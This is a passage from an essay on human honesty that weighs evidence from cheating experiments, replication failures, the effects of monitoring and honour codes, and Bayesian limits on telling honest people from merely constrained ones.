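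One reply is statistical. A single test is a poor measure of anyone, and the Spearman–Brown formula used earlier for days of lying works for tests as well. With an average correlation of 0.23, the combined score from nine tests has a reliability of:

> 9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = about 0.73

A teacher who saw each child in nine different situations could rank the children fairly well by honesty. Roger Burton reanalysed the original data in 1963 and also found signs of a modest general tendency to be honest. This is evidence against the claim that children don't differ in overall honesty. But a ranking shows only who cheats less than others, and even the child at the top may cheat when faced with certain temptations. If the firm used nine tests to choose a bookkeeper for its office abroad, it would be more likely to hire an honest one, but it still wouldn't know what she would do there.

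Another reply is that virtue was always supposed to be rare. We would expect a low average correlation if a few children were honest everywhere and the rest weren't. Aristotle would hardly have been surprised, especially about children, who are still learning. This reply seems correct, but it protects honesty as an ideal by admitting that most people who seem honest in one setting may not be honest in the next. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* similarly quotes one of the researchers, Ralph Hertwig, as saying that dishonesty is "not simply an individual characteristic", because it also depends systematically on the situation.

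### Does honesty take effort?

Ruth deleted a false date after a struggle, while Ada may never have considered typing one. Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton tested a version of this contrast in 2009. One hypothesis was that honest people actively resist temptation. The other, which the researchers called "Grace", was that honest people don't feel much temptation. The brain scans favoured Grace, because people who behaved honestly showed no extra activity in areas associated with self-control when they passed up a chance to cheat.

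Sebastian Speer, Ale Smidts and Maarten Boksem (2020) found that how honest people are when they can't be checked may depend on the person. They scanned the brains of 40 people while they looked for differences between pairs of pictures. Participants earned money whenever they said they had found three differences, and didn't have to point them out. Some pairs had only one or two, so the researchers could tell who was cheating on each trial, which isn't possible in a die-roll study. Some participants cheated rarely and others nearly all the time.

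Brain areas associated with self-control were more active when people who often cheated were honest, and when people who were usually honest cheated. The researchers conclude that self-control helps people override their default, whether that is to cheat or to be honest. Frequent cheaters also had stronger responses in an area linked to expecting a reward, while honest participants showed more activity in a network linked to thinking about oneself. A later study by the same group, using EEG to record electrical activity on the scalp, had results consistent with these findings.

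If this is right, some people tell the truth without effort, like Ada, and others resemble Ruth on a good day. It also fits Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence rather well. But 40 people is a small sample for a claim about individual differences, and an active brain area doesn't necessarily mean a felt struggle, since the same area can be active for other reasons, such as surprise at doing something unusual. The scans also can't show why honesty came easily to those who were usually honest. Someone who told the truth purely out of habit might have scans that look the same as Ada's.

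Another way to study effort is to hurry people. Shaul Shalvi, Ori Eldar and Yoella Bereby-Meyer reported in 2012 that people under time pressure lied more about the result of a die roll, which suggested that lying is automatic and honesty takes time. Two later preregistered replications, in which the researchers fixed their methods and analyses in advance, didn't find the effect. So the experiment gives little support to the view that everyone's first impulse is to lie.

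### Are most people neither honest nor dishonest?

Miller has drawn a general conclusion from research of this kind. He thinks most people have neither the virtue of honesty nor the vice of dishonesty, but a mixed character that leads them to cheat in some situations and not in others. His argument can be put as follows:

1. An honest person would reliably not cheat, even when she could get away with it.
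2. Most people do cheat in some situations where they think they can get away with it.
3. A dishonest person would generally cheat whenever it paid, and would have no strong objection to cheating.
4. Most people cheat much less than they could, and believe that cheating is wrong.
5. So most people are neither honest nor dishonest.

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely argued in 2008 that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Miller discusses this explanation in *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty*. He doesn't count protecting one's self-image as a virtuous motive, so even when people limit their cheating, honesty may not be the reason.

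Much of the research he cites there has since come into doubt. The clearest example is a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman, which reported that people are more truthful on a form if they sign an honesty statement at the top instead of at the bottom. In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they couldn't replicate the result. In 2021 Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data from one of the 2012 paper's experiments, which looked at the mileage drivers reported to a car insurer. The journal retracted the paper the same year.

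One of the best-known results in Mazar, Amir and Ariely's own paper also failed to replicate. They had reported that people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before a matrix task didn't cheat, while people who recalled ten books they had read did. In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication with 4,674 participants from 19 laboratories. Among people with a chance to cheat, those who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more matrices than those who recalled books, a difference compatible with no effect. In the original study, the Commandments group had claimed about 1.45 fewer.

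Miller also cites experiments by Gino and co-authors. These tested whether people cheat more after seeing someone else cheat, when wearing sunglasses they believe are designer fakes, or in a dimly lit room, and whether thinking about time makes them cheat less. In 2023 journals retracted three papers that Gino had co-written, none of them cited by Miller, after Data Colada and an investigation at Harvard found signs of altered data. Gino denies falsifying any data. A retraction doesn't show that a person's other papers are wrong, but it seems sensible not to rely on the Gino findings that Miller cites until independent teams have repeated them.

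Premises 2 and 4 don't depend on anything Gino or Ariely helped to write. The Zurich experiments and most of the other die-roll and coin-flip studies come from different researchers, and they show the same mixture of lying and restraint. The evidence from matrix tasks is more doubtful, partly because Mazar, Amir and Ariely's paper made them popular. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs that matrix-task studies with striking results were more likely to be published, and their corrections for this lower the average result considerably.

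The loss is greater for the claim that reminding people of their values makes them more honest. Miller needs something like this to be true, because it would show that even people who cheat care about honesty. A 2025 experiment by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* helps his case. The researchers tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game where they could evade tax. Ten oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. An oath without a penalty would hardly affect people who didn't care about honesty at all, though some may have cared only about looking consistent.

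Other studies, including those of the sealed envelopes in Zurich and the wallets, also support the idea that people hold back to protect their self-image. But those studies suggest that people have other motives too, such as concern for a wallet's owner, which Miller would accept as virtuous. The evidence doesn't show that most people who hold back do so only to feel good about themselves.

Premise 2 also has a gap, because it is about individuals and most of the experiments are about groups. In coin-flip tasks, for example, roughly 70 per cent of people who could have lied told the truth. Suppose that 40 per cent of people would lie in each of five different situations. If they were always the same people, the other 60 per cent would never lie, and most people could be honest. If lying in one situation were unrelated to lying in another, only about 8 per cent (0.6⁵) would never lie. Hartshorne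 and May's low correlations suggest that the share is much nearer to 8 per cent than to 60, at least for children. Miller's conclusion therefore depends more on a 1928 study than on the newer experiments, and it would be stronger if someone tested thousands of adults in similarly varied situations.

It also depends on how much a small lie counts. Someone who overstates a die roll to gain two francs, in what feels like a game, may still tell her employer and her friends the truth when she stands to lose a lot by it. She could still count as honest under Miller's definition despite a single lapse in a laboratory. But the lapse is some evidence about her honesty, since she lied for very little.

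With these qualifications, Miller is probably right that most people fall somewhere between Ada and Ben. Glaucon was wrong about a substantial minority, who told the truth when a lie was safe and profitable. The experiments show less about why they did so. Some of the Zurich students who admitted to rolling a six may have cared about the truth, while others may have suspected a hidden camera or thought that two or three francs weren't worth the discomfort of lying.

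## Does enforcement build honesty or wear it away?

The experiments with dice and wallets test people on a single day, so they can't show how those people became as honest as they are, or whether earlier enforcement played a part. Suppose an auditor with the bank's records has questioned Ben every year for ten years, and the firm then ends the audits to save money. Ten years of telling the truth may have made him someone who tells it even without an audit. But they may also have taught him that catching false dates is the auditor's job, so that he now lies more readily than he would have at the start.

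### Habit and crowding out

Aristotle makes the classic case that enforcement builds honesty in the last chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (X.9). He thinks argument alone can't make most people good, because they avoid bad acts out of fear of penalties rather than shame. Habit must first prepare the soul, as a farmer prepares soil for seed, so that a person comes to enjoy and hate the right things. Aristotle therefore wants laws to govern children's upbringing, since a way of life stops being painful once people are used to it. On this account, penalties get a learner to act well, practice removes his reluctance, and only then can he appreciate the reasons for acting well.

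Aristotle doesn't expect this to work on everyone. He says adults need laws too, because most people respond to punishment more than to what is noble. So a law could keep a man truthful all his life without making him honest.

The economist Bruno Frey argued for the opposite effect in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (1993). Monitoring makes shirking riskier, but employees also take it as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them, which may make them care less about doing the job well. Economists call it crowding out when an outside incentive or control weakens a person's own motive. Samuel Bowles describes several ways this can happen in *The Moral Economy* (2016). People can infer from a penalty what the person who set it thinks of them, or that they should look after their own interests, as in a market. Over time, penalties can also affect which values people learn.

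Crowding out can stay hidden for years. Sam, the bookkeeper with mixed motives, would give up as much as £600 out of regard for the truth and another £600 out of fear of the auditor's records. While the audits continue, he turns down any bonus below £1,200 that he would have to lie to get. Suppose the audits slowly halve his regard for the truth, to £300. He still turns down anything below £900, so if his bonus is always about £800, the auditor notices no change. When the audits end, he will lie for £500, which he would have refused before they began.

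What people say under monitoring is therefore poor evidence of how monitoring affects their honesty. Better evidence comes from how they behave in unmonitored tasks during the same period, or how they behave after the monitoring ends. Only these two outcomes bear on internalised honesty, which rests on a person's own values and persists without external constraint. Many of the best-known studies measure neither.

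### The watcher in the tower

People could also keep monitoring themselves after the monitor has gone. In the late eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon, with cells in a ring around a central tower. A guard in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see the guard, so they never know whether he is looking. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the philosopher Michel Foucault took this as a model of how modern schools, factories and hospitals control people. Foucault argued that a prisoner who knows he is always visible starts to check his own behaviour and becomes "the principle of his own subjection", so the tower can be empty much of the time.

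This could mean that the prisoner behaves well because he thinks the guard might be looking, just as Ben tells the truth when he wrongly thinks the auditor's folder is full. In that case, he would stop behaving well if he saw the governor brick up the tower. It could also mean that he has adopted the guard's attitude toward him, and would go on disapproving of himself even in an empty prison.

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci have a scale that separates these cases. Their self-determination theory, which they summarised in a 2000 article in *American Psychologist*, ranks motives by how far a person has made them his own. Applied to the repair bill, it looks roughly like this:

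| Type of motive | Why Ben says December | What he says if he knows nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| External | The auditor has the bank's records. | January |
| Introjected | He would feel guilty or ashamed if he lied. | December, as long as the guilt lasts |
| Identified | He thinks it matters that people get accurate answers. | December |
| Integrated | He thinks so, and it fits with the rest of what he values. | December |

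Introjection, Ryan and Deci's term for taking in a rule without accepting it, can't be detected by removing the auditor. A man who tells the truth only to avoid guilt will still tell it when no one is checking, but he experiences the rule as pressure. He resembles the boy in Sungwoo Um's example, whose strict mother left him obsessed with not lying.

A person seems to have made a rule her own when she would keep it with nobody watching and agrees with the reasons for it. Agreeing with the reasons matters most in cases the rule doesn't mention. If Ben feels guilty only about false statements, he may be relieved to find that he can mislead the auditor by saying "I entered it on 4 January" without feeling bad. If he thinks people should get accurate answers, that sentence will bother him as much as a lie, as the skill model of honesty would predict.

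Foucault would probably be suspicious of the lower half of the table too, since a man's sincere endorsement of a rule may only show how well the panopticon has worked. Aristotle's well-brought-up citizen also acquired his values before he could question them. A reasonable reply is that people can examine a value later, knowing where it came from. Ben might learn that years of audits gave him his dislike of false dates and still be glad of it. He would be less likely to be glad of a habit of standing up whenever a manager entered the room.

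### While the monitoring lasts

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied employees who phoned people to ask for donations. The company paid them more for getting more pledges, which tempted some to report pledges that nobody had made. To catch this, it called back a sample of the supposed donors. For the experiment, the company varied how many of the detected false pledges it reported to the call centres, so monitoring seemed tighter at some times than at others.

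A significant fraction of employees behaved as "rational cheaters", reporting more false pledges when the risk of being caught seemed lower. But many others didn't respond to changes in the perceived risk. The difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them in general.

This experiment measures honesty, since reporting a pledge that nobody made is a lie, but only honesty under monitoring, because the company never stopped checking. The employees who didn't respond may have been like Ada, or they may not have noticed the change, or they may have liked their employer too much to cheat it. Whatever the explanation, the results are evidence against the view that trusting people more is enough to make all of them honest.

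The best-known experiment on crowding out doesn't involve honesty. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), gave one player, the agent, 120 points. He could transfer as many as he liked to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one he gave up. Before that, the principal chose whether to leave him free or to force him to transfer at least a set minimum. Agents said in advance how much they would transfer in each case:

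| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer if the principal imposed it | Average transfer if the principal left the agent free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Principals who imposed the lowest minimum got less than half as much as those who imposed none. Many agents said they saw control as a sign of distrust. The highest minimum did much less damage because it forced selfish agents to give more, which made up for most of what the others held back.

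Nobody in this game could lie, so it measures generosity rather than honesty. It also uses prevention, not monitoring, since a controlled agent couldn't transfer less than the minimum. The closest counterpart in an audit might be what Ada volunteers. Checking records can't make her mention a problem that the auditor forgot to ask about, and she might stop mentioning such problems if the auditor treats her as a suspect. But it is doubtful how far the result generalises, even for generosity. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the treatments with the two lower minimums on new groups of students, and mostly found much smaller hidden costs.

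*Stripped of Agency* (2022), by Chase Thiel and colleagues, makes a stronger claim about real employees. The researchers surveyed more than 100 American workers and found that monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. This could easily be because employers monitor people who already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 employees a series of tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who thought they were being monitored cheated more.

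Thiel and colleagues suggest that people under surveillance felt their overseer was responsible for their conduct, so they relied less on their own sense of right and wrong. The effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly. The experiment is more relevant than Falk and Kosfeld's because it measures honesty directly. But the cheating took place while the surveillance was on. If participants assumed the surveillance didn't cover the cheating, they were in effect doing an unmonitored task, and the result is some evidence that monitoring wears honesty away. If they assumed it did, the result is hard to understand, because they took a greater risk for the same reward.

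### Meanwhile, where nobody checks

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2013; journal version 2016), Belot and Schröder ran an experiment using a job that gave workers several ways to behave badly. They hired 91 students in Germany, for €20 each, to identify the country of origin of euro coins. Each student took home four boxes holding 780 coins in total, worth €114.70, and chose an exact time to return them the next day.

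One group faced no checks. The others knew the researchers would check one box for mistakes. In the weak version, a student who made more than ten mistakes in that box lost €1. In the strong version, a student who made more than two lost €15. The researchers did not mention any penalties for being late or keeping coins.

| | No monitoring | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
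| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |

Only the strong penalty reduced mistakes. Belot and Schröder put the reduction at 40 per cent, though the averages in the table imply about a third. Both kinds of monitoring made students about 35 percentage points more likely to be late. Spending longer on careful work does not seem to explain this, because allowing for the hours students said they had worked made no difference, and lateness rose by about as much under a €1 penalty as under a €15 one. Belot and Schröder conclude that students resented the distrust and retaliated by being late because it costs nothing and feels much less wrong than stealing.

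Lateness is at most a broken promise, so the theft figures are more relevant to honesty. Two of the nine thieves swapped a rare coin for a common one of the same value and said nothing, which is a kind of deception. The number of thieves didn't differ with monitoring, but with only three thieves in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect that doubled their number. The theft wasn't completely unmonitored either, since a student who knew that someone would go through one of her boxes might have worried that they would notice a missing coin. If monitoring made some students more willing to steal and others more afraid to, the two effects could have cancelled out.

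Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval separate the two settings more clearly in *The spillover effects of monitoring institution on unethical behavior across contexts*. They observed whether passengers on a large city's public transport had paid their fares. Later, in the street, where there were no inspectors, they gave the passengers a chance to accept money they weren't entitled to. The published version, *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* (2021), reports that passengers who had met ticket inspectors were more likely to take the money. This is probably the most direct evidence that enforcement crowds out honesty, as opposed to effort or generosity. However, the study measured behaviour only shortly after an inspection, so the passengers may have been briefly annoyed rather than less honest.

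Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee studied a much longer exposure in *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (2011). They tested 84 children aged three and four at two private schools in West Africa. At one school, teachers beat, slapped or pinched children in front of the others, even for offenses as minor as forgetting a pencil. At the other, teachers used reprimands and time-outs. An experimenter asked each child to identify a hidden toy by its sound, told the child not to peek, and left the room. When she came back, she asked whether the child had peeked.

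Most children at both schools peeked. Of those who did, nearly all at the punitive school lied about it, compared with a little over half at the other. The experimenter also asked the children what they thought the toy was. Those who had denied peeking could reveal the lie by naming the toy at once, and children from the punitive school were better at avoiding this. Punishment seemed to have made them both more willing to lie and more skilled at it.

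This study measures honesty directly, in a situation where the children thought nobody had seen them. But parents chose the schools, and parents who choose a school that beats children may also be harsher at home. Talwar and Lee had only one school of each kind, so any other difference between the two might explain the result. The study also tests a particular kind of enforcement, in which teachers punish misbehaviour in general, so a child who has already misbehaved has more to gain from a lie. Ben would be in a similar position if the firm dismissed bookkeepers for innocent mistakes. Aristotle could accept all this and say that the school was teaching the wrong habit, because its pupils practised concealment every day.

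### After the monitoring ends

The clearest case of enforcement having an effect that outlasts it concerns punctuality. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections rose and eventually roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later, parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

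Bowles treats this as a central example of crowding out, but there is another explanation. Before the fine, parents may have thought that being late would get them into serious trouble. When the fine turned out to be ten shekels, less than $3 at the time, they learned that it wouldn't, and they still knew this after the centres abolished the fine. Their sense of obligation to the teachers needn't have changed. The same could happen with honesty. If Ben learned that the penalty for a false date was only £10, he might lie more often afterwards simply because he had stopped worrying.

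In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand found an effect consistent with Aristotle's view. Participants first played a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas. For some, each game had a seven in eight chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted eight rounds on average, and players stood to lose by cheating because their partner could retaliate. For others, the chance was only one in eight, so most games ended after one round and players stood to gain by cheating. Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, in which nobody could retaliate. People who had played the long games gave more, trusted more, and were more willing to punish selfishness. The effect was concentrated among people who tended to rely on intuition rather than deliberation, as one would expect if habit caused it.

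These participants cooperated more but didn't tell the truth more often, and the habit had to last only for the rest of the session. Their partners enforced cooperation, rather than an authority, which may help explain why the result differs from the one in Haifa. In the long games, people could see that cooperating made both players better off, so they had some reason to approve of it. Parents who paid a fine learned little about why punctuality mattered to the teachers.

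The best evidence on truthfulness over years comes from tax. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), by Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw, used a British programme that selected taxpayers for audit at random, covering more than 53,000 returns. People who had been audited reported owing more tax for five years afterwards. Only those whose returns had contained errors changed what they reported, and the effect lasted longer for stable kinds of income. The researchers think the best explanation is that an audit gives the tax office information that makes later misreporting easier to spot. If an audit establishes that a landlord collects £12,000 a year in rent, he can't easily report £5,000 the next year. In such a case, the audit has a lasting effect because it still constrains what he can report, not necessarily because it made him more honest.

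Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz looked at a much longer timescale in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016). They had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die in private and report the result, then compared the reports with an index of corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud in each country. The index dated from 2003, when most participants were too young to have contributed to it. People from countries with more rule-breaking claimed higher rolls. This fits Aristotle's view that growing up under good laws makes people more honest, and the task measures honesty when nobody can check. But the finding is a correlation, and honest parents might both raise honest children and produce less corrupt governments. Countries with little corruption also don't necessarily watch their citizens more closely.

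None of these studies measured how often people lied after years of enforced truthfulness had completely ended. The results suggest that some kinds of enforcement build honesty and others wear it away. Checks that people find insulting, or punishments that give them more to hide, seem likely to make them less honest when nobody is looking. People seem more likely to accept rules as their own when they can see the benefits. Neither conclusion is secure, because the evidence for the first comes from a few mostly small studies, and the best experiment supporting the second measured cooperation rather than honesty.

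### Honour codes

Some American universities have long had traditional honour codes, under which students sign a pledge not to cheat and teachers leave the room during exams. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño, in *Academic Dishonesty: Honor Codes and Other Contextual Influences* (1993), surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 colleges and found that students at colleges with codes admitted to less cheating. In McCabe's later surveys, serious cheating on tests was typically between a third and a half lower at colleges with codes.

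That is the opposite of what one would expect if only supervision kept students honest, but the comparison has a serious flaw. The codes may have attracted honest students rather than made students honest, since people who value honesty may be drawn to a college with a code, and many colleges with traditional codes are small, private and selective. The figures also come from students' own reports, and students who have signed a pledge not to cheat may be more reluctant to admit cheating.

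If codes make people honest, the effect should outlast college. McCabe, Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield (1996) surveyed business people who were graduates of two colleges, one with a code and one without. A college code was associated with less unethical behaviour at work only in combination with how strongly the graduate's employer enforced its own code. This is weak evidence that codes instil lasting honesty, and a study of only two colleges can't settle the question. It suggests that habits from college may need some support from later surroundings.

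An honour code doesn't remove external constraint either. Under Princeton's, which dates from 1893, students pledge their honour that they haven't broken the code, and they must report anyone they suspect of breaking it. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) explains that the faculty regarded the duty to report as a substitute for supervision by teachers, with students expected to monitor one another.

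By the 2020s, students at Princeton and Stanford rarely reported each other for cheating. According to an Inside Higher Ed article reposted by AACRAO, the American registrars' association, 30 per cent of 501 graduating Princeton students surveyed in 2025 admitted cheating at least once. Forty-five per cent had known of another student's violation and chosen not to report it, while 0.4 per cent had made a report. Stanford's code, which students wrote in 1921, had the same problem. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026), students reported two of the 136 violations in 2018–19 and none of the 393 in 2020–21.

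Both universities have now brought supervision back. On 11 May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted, with one person against, to have teaching staff supervise all in-class exams from 1 July (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). Stanford lifted its ban on supervision in 2023 and started a pilot the next year. In April 2026, its Faculty Senate voted unanimously to let all teachers supervise in-person exams from 1 September. Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring* stresses that supervision is optional. But at Middlebury, where the economics department has supervised exams since 2014, a proposal to extend this to the whole college failed in December 2025.

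Jarrett and Gordin give several reasons for Princeton's change. Students can now cheat by using AI on a small device, which the person at the next desk is unlikely to notice. Students have also become unwilling to put their names to a report because they fear being exposed and shamed on social media. Jarrett and Gordin add that students and teachers don't expect supervision to end cheating, but do believe it will significantly deter it.

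Several Princeton graduates made much the same objection as Frey in letters to the university's alumni magazine. One wrote that supervision implies that the university expects students to cheat and then lie about it when they sign the pledge. In a survey of 806 Princeton students, 50.1 per cent favoured supervision and 44.9 per cent opposed it.

Many students who want supervision presumably want it for other people. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, co-chair of Stanford's working group on academic integrity, said that the old system put an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026). They had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their classmates. *Weak* enforcement can wear honesty away in this way. Glaucon said people would privately think a just man with the ring a fool,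 and an honest student who sees others cheat and get better grades may come to feel like one. McCabe and Treviño's survey is consistent with this, since students' own cheating was more closely related to what they believed about their classmates' cheating than to anything else the survey measured. Supervision could therefore protect an honest student's motive even though she doesn't need it herself.

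It isn't yet clear whether enforcement builds honesty or wears it away. The teachers in Stanford's pilot reported that supervision made the standards clearer and left students less frustrated, but these are impressions, not counts of cheating. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) appeared three months after Princeton's new rule took effect, so the trend it describes largely predates the rule. Case counts are also a poor guide, because a supervisor who catches more cheats raises the count even if fewer people cheat.

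Fewer violations in supervised exams would show only that deterrence works. It would be more useful to know how often students cheat on the essays and problem sets they still do without supervision. Compared with similar universities that kept unsupervised exams, Princeton should see more of this cheating if supervision crowds out honesty, and less if supervision builds honesty or reassures students that honest work isn't a disadvantage. Researchers would need anonymous surveys that measure cheating on exams and on unsupervised work separately. The 30 per cent figure from the 2025 survey doesn't separate the two, so it can't serve as a baseline.

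## How can anyone tell an honest person from a constrained one?

A university that supervises all its exams may deter cheating, but it also loses a way to find out which students would have been honest without supervision. Ada and Ben's firm has the same problem. Its manager wants one of them to run the office abroad, where the bank sends no records, and his only evidence is a file of true answers from each. How much he can learn from the file depends on how likely someone like Ben was to give the same answers.

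### What a hundred true answers are worth

Suppose every bookkeeper belongs to one of two types. Ada's type lies in answer to 2 per cent of questions whether or not anyone can check, because even honest people lapse occasionally. Ben's type also lies 2 per cent of the time when watched, but 40 per cent of the time when unwatched. The manager has no idea which type a new candidate is, so he starts from even odds. He can then apply Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in:

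> new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence from Ada's type / chance of the evidence from Ben's type)

Suppose the candidate has given 100 true answers to an auditor with full records. An honest person and a constrained one would each do this with a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the odds stay even, and another thousand true answers to the auditor wouldn't change them.

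Ten true answers from an unwatched candidate are much better evidence. Ada's type would give them with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7 per cent, and Ben's type with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. The first probability is about 135 times the second, so the odds that the candidate is Ada's type are now about 135 to 1, or a probability of about 99 per cent.

But the manager can use these ten answers only if he knows they were true. Somebody must therefore be able to check them, though the candidate must think nobody can. The manager might keep the bank's records in his own office while the auditor questions the candidate without them. The session is then a secret test, and the candidate may realize this.

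Suppose Ben's type has an 80 per cent chance of knowing that the whole session is a test. If he knows, he lies only 2 per cent of the time, as he does whenever someone is watching. His chance of giving ten true answers is then:

> 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.654 + 0.001 = 0.655

Ada's type behaves the same way whether or not she recognises the test, so her chance is still 0.817. The fraction falls from 135 to about 1.25, and the probability that the candidate is Ada's type is only about 56 per cent.

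| Evidence | Chance from Ada's type | Chance from Ben's type | Probability of Ada's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watched truths | 13.3% | 13.3% | 50% |
| 10 unwatched truths | 81.7% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 10 truths in a test that Ben's type probably recognises | 81.7% | 65.5% | 56% |

Making the session longer hardly helps. If q is the chance that Ben's type recognises the test, no number of true answers can raise the probability that the person is honest above 1/(1 + q), which is 55.6 per cent when q is 0.8. To be 95 per cent sure, the manager would need a test that Ben's type recognises at most about one time in twenty.

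He would do better to spread his questions out. Suppose he slips one test question into each of ten ordinary weeks, and someone like Ben has a separate 80 per cent chance of spotting each one. Ten truthful answers would then raise the probability that the person is honest to 69 per cent, and a hundred would make it nearly certain. This assumes that spotting one test is unrelated to spotting the next, which is optimistic, because someone with a friend in the manager's office will spot them all.

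The manager learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. On a single question that Ben's type has an 80 per cent chance of recognising as a test, a true answer raises the probability that the person is Ada's type from 50 to 52 per cent, while a lie lowers it to 17 per cent. A person who lies has probably not noticed the test, but one who tells the truth may be honest or may only have recognised it.

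Real people don't come in two types. If the alternative to Ada is someone who lies 10 per cent of the time when unwatched, ten unwatched truths would make the manager only 70 per cent sure that he had found an Ada, and he would need 54 to reach 99 per cent. He would also have to ask questions where the truth hurts, because both types would answer any others truthfully.

No number of unwatched tests would separate Ada from Esther, who believes God punishes every lie, because Esther always thinks she is watched. A man who feels guilty about false statements but not about misleading ones would also pass. The manager could catch him by asking a question he can dodge with a true sentence, such as "I entered it on 4 January". So a good test of honesty must give people a chance to mislead with true statements as well as to lie.

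### Rewards, fines and publicity

In the example, both types tell the truth at exactly the same rate when watched, so a true answer is no evidence of which type gave it. More often, watching only makes true answers less informative. Bénabou and Tirole work out how much less in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006).

People in the model differ in how much they care about a good cause and how much they care about money. Each person contributes up to the point where the cost of giving a little more equals the sum of three motives: concern for the cause, the material reward, and the wish to look good. An observer sees only the contribution, so she can infer the sum but not the size of each motive.

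In the simplest version, concern for the cause and concern for money vary independently, and everyone cares equally about looking good. The observer starts from what she knows about people in general. If someone contributes more than she expected, she should raise her estimate of how much he cares about the cause, but only by a fraction of the surprise:

> fraction = 1 / (1 + y² × variance in concern for money / variance in concern for the cause)

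Here y is the size of the reward for each unit contributed. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1 with no reward, a half when y is 1, a fifth when y is 2 and a tenth when y is 3. Fines have the same effect as rewards, since squaring y removes its sign. A heavy penalty for false dates would therefore make a true date weaker evidence that a bookkeeper cares about the truth, even if she would have told the truth without it.

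The formula also shows that a reward weakens the evidence because the observer doesn't know how strongly it moved this particular person. If everyone cared about money to the same degree, she could subtract the reward's effect, and the fraction would stay at 1 however large the reward. Bénabou and Tirole have giving blood and volunteering in mind rather than telling the truth, and their contributors can give a little more or a little less, whereas Ben has to say December or January. If fear is strong enough to make everybody say December, the observer can't learn anything from his answer.

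An incentive takes away honest people's chance to show what they are like. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent when offered about $7, and 53 per cent when they could pass the payment on to a cancer charity. The figures for men were 28, 37 and 33 per cent. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the women cared more about being caring people, or about seeming so, and that the payment spoiled the gesture. That fits the numbers, but they had to assume this difference between men and women to explain the difference in the results.

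People may have the same trouble judging themselves. Bénabou and Tirole point out that actions are easier to remember than motives, so people partly infer what they are like from what they have done. A bookkeeper who has worked under full audit since she was 21 may not know whether she is more like Ada or Ben.

Publicity has a similar effect to money. More people do a good deed when more people will hear about it, but observers start to suspect that they want applause. Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, apply this to a whole society. An authority decides how visible people's conduct will be, and later has to choose a policy that suits what people value. Greater visibility makes people behave better, but it also makes their behaviour a poorer guide to their values, because the authority can't tell how much of it comes from fear of disapproval. Ali and Bénabou conclude that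 even a benevolent authority that could publicise everything at no cost should leave people some privacy.

Their model is about learning what a population values rather than judging one person, but a firm sometimes needs to learn about a population too. Suppose Ada's firm has 50 branches and is thinking of opening offices in several countries where it can't check anything. If it has always checked every date at every branch, its dates are accurate, but it doesn't know what share of its bookkeepers would be truthful without checks. If it had left a few minor questions unchecked at the time and looked into them later, it would have accepted some false answers but learned roughly what to expect abroad.

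### The liar who waits

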